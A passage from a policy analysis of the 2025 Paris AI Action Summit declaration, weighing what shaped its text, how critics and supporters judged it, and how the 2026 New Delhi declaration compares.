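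Shared authors are harder to rule out because the declaration's drafters are anonymous. The OECD, Inria and Hugging Face all had links to one or both conferences and were on the first list of signatories, but signing the declaration does not show that they helped write it.

The strongest personal link is the commission that Anne Bouverot and Philippe Aghion co-chaired. That commission published its report, *AI: our ambition for France*, in 2024, according to the Paris Peace Forum. If Aghion's ideas about competition reached the declaration, they probably did so through that work rather than through a talk he gave three days after the Commission submitted the final version.

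On the IASEAI side, Moës told Transformer that the energy observatory matched recommendations his organisation had received before the summit, again through a consultation rather than the conference. This is the best evidence that anyone who spoke at either conference contributed to the text, although other people may have suggested an observatory too.

National governments could influence the declaration more directly than the conferences could. The Austrian Parliament (2025) lists a document on the draft statement dated 31 January, the same day as a video conference of EU officials. A scientist who wanted to change the wording in January would have had a better chance by contacting a ministry than by preparing a speech.

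Bad timing only partly explains IASEAI's lack of success. The Future of Life Institute (2024), whose president is Max Tegmark, prepared recommendations for the French organisers in November 2024, leaving plenty of time to use them. The declaration still contained nothing on Tegmark's main concern, so the organisers had probably heard the argument and rejected it.

Maria Ressa's talk cannot have been the source of the declaration's sentence on information integrity, because the sentence was already in the January draft. The subject also had other advocates, including the Forum on Information and Democracy, which repeated its request for rules on it the day before the conferences opened.

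### The host's role

The French government's role in both is a likely reason the declaration resembles the Palaiseau conference. The government was closely involved in the conference, and its officials probably drafted the declaration. If the same government helps choose the speakers and writes the declaration, the speakers and the declaration can agree without either influencing the other.

The requests distinctive to Palaiseau are one test of how far the declaration reflected the conference there. The declaration has nothing resembling Jordan's proposal to regulate equilibria, which few people outside his field would have thought of. Danielle Allen's wish for citizens to have more power is at most faintly reflected in the phrase "multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach", which was in the January draft and is common in diplomacy. The overlap is largely in subjects the French government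 had already put on the summit's agenda.

But the government didn't simply arrange for scientists to endorse its text. One of the main plenary talks in Palaiseau was Bengio's presentation of the International AI Safety Report, which the declaration ignores. The programme's emphasis on collective intelligence also more likely came from Jordan, its chair, than from the Élysée.

American pressure might also explain why the declaration contains nothing on loss of control. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a report in The Times that the United States had demanded a text without any mention of existential risk, the environmental impacts of AI or the United Nations. The declaration covers energy and the UN, so if France was trying to satisfy the United States, it met only one of the three demands. France may have wanted to leave out existential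 risk anyway, because Bouverot had already dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them.

### What the critics said

Alistair Knott complained that the declaration "doesn't even mention the International AI Safety Report", and the report is indeed absent from the published text, the leaked January draft and the copy of 7 February. The report came out the day before the date on the leaked draft, so the omission was hardly an oversight. Mentioning it would not have committed the signatories to anything. They mentioned the planned UN scientific panel and wanted to avoid "duplication", so some of them may have preferred not to promote a rival source of advice, but no official has given that reason. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* similarly criticises governments for making no substantial safety commitments even though the finished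 report was available.

Tegmark's criticism was stronger but less accurate. According to Knott, Tegmark said the declaration "completely ignores the scientific and political consensus" that governments had reached at Bletchley Park on smarter-than-human AI. Governments did accept at Bletchley that "substantial risks" could come from "unintended issues of control", and the Paris text has no equivalent. But that wording does not refer to machines smarter than people, and scientists had no consensus about such machines, as the speakers in Palaiseau had just shown.

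Tegmark also blamed the text's weakness for countries' refusal to sign, as Davies reported in *Devoid of any meaning* (2025). His explanation fits Britain's stated reasons but not the position of the United States, whose vice president wanted less attention to safety.

Paul Salmon, a professor of human factors who had attended the IASEAI conference, tried to explain why governments paid so little attention to safety. In an article that week, republished as the University of the Sunshine Coast's *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, he blamed these beliefs:

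- AGI is only science fiction.
- Today's AI is not worth worrying about.
- Today's AI is not very clever, so it is easy to control.
- Regulation would be enough to make AI safe.
- The risk comes from the technology alone.

The first belief matches Bouverot's remark almost word for word. The fourth, too much trust in regulation, is a poor explanation for the declaration, because governments that held it would presumably have promised some regulation. Salmon answered the fifth by arguing that safety depends on how people, organisations and machines interact, and that controlling each component separately is not enough. Jordan had said much the same in Palaiseau to argue against regulating algorithms, whereas Salmon thought regulation was crucial but needed support from standards, training and incident reporting.

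Other critics wanted different things. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, told Davies that the declaration did not deal adequately with "real-world risks and harms". He also wanted more discussion of whether smaller and poorer countries could get computing power and fair terms from large technology companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to cover the risks of AI, economic disruption and how democracies could keep their lead. Bengio also thought the summit had missed its chance to deal with major risks, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). To satisfy both Leslie and Amodei, the declaration would have had to be much longer or much more specific.

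### The case for the declaration

The French organisers defended the wider agenda as more inclusive. In the French government's press kit, Bouverot wrote that they had consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations, and that people around the world did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI but wanted a say in how companies design it and how governments regulate it. She described the change of subject as "a shift from science fiction to reality". For a country with few data centres and no leading AI company, access to the technology can reasonably seem more urgent than the risk that a laboratory in California loses control of it.

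Some academics agreed. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called the summit "energizing" and said governments should lead with "science, not science fiction" (Stanford HAI, *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*). MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, welcomed the move away from "AI safety" altogether.

The wider agenda explains why the declaration covers jobs, energy and development, but not why safety received so little attention. A sentence on thresholds would have fit in its six paragraphs. It is also odd, if science was to come first, that the signatories left out the one scientific review that governments had commissioned for these summits.

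Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, gave a better explanation in Davies's article, although she meant it as a criticism. She said that when so many countries draft a text together, looking for the smallest common denominator often produces "a very weak statement, or even platitudes".

If each government independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a particular sentence, a group of 29 governments, the number at Bletchley Park, would accept it unanimously about 23% of the time. With 58 governments, the chance falls to about 5%. Real governments influence each other, and a host can ignore some objections, but the chance of unanimity still falls as more countries join.

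This convincingly explains why the declaration had no binding terms, but it explains less well why the text said less than was agreed in Seoul, where the pledge on thresholds was also voluntary. France could also have chosen a stronger text with fewer signatures. It settled on a weak one, which the United States and Britain still did not sign.

Safety may have been a low priority for the leaders themselves. OpenAI executives told Axios that in private meetings, leaders were more interested in getting huge data centres built in their countries than in discussing safety. OpenAI wants governments to welcome data centres, so its executives are not neutral witnesses, but the investment announcements that week support their account.

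### Whether the New Delhi declaration came closer

India held the next summit in February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted its declaration. Britain also signed, and the later list on the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 names: 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency that finances farming.

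The text moved further away from what IASEAI had asked for. It does not contain the words "safety" or "risk" or mention information integrity, and governments again left out AGI and the International AI Safety Report. They used the word "voluntary" ten times, and in the section on security they endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures", which are close to the opposite of a binding standard.

Compared with the requests made in Palaiseau, the changes are mixed. The signatories wanted to increase the availability of "AI research infrastructure". This is closer than anything in the Paris text to Thierry Coulhon's request for computing power, and somewhat closer to IASEAI's request for research funding, but they did not say who would pay. They were also more specific about education, covering AI literacy, vocational training and the training of public officials. They still mentioned energy efficiency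 and open-source AI, the latter qualified by "where appropriate".

But the declaration leaves out market concentration and instead includes a voluntary charter to make AI resources cheaper and easier to obtain. Aghion and many of the scientists in Palaiseau wanted to keep countries from depending entirely on two or three foreign companies, which could still happen if access to AI were cheap.

Diplomats again finished the text early. Member states received the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) on 13 February, and it differs from the published version only in spelling, punctuation and similar details. Stuart Russell made his appeal in New Delhi a week later, as Digital Watch reported.

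The New Delhi text came closest to what the United States had reportedly demanded in Paris. It has nothing on existential risk or the United Nations, and its only environmental topic is AI's demand for energy and natural resources. It also omits the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which were in the title of the Paris declaration.

Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi text is harder to explain, given its objections to the Paris one. The New Delhi text has even less on global governance, and its section on security is mainly about making AI systems secure and trustworthy. Either Britain had lowered its standards in a year, or its objections had mattered less to its decision in Paris than the American refusal to sign.
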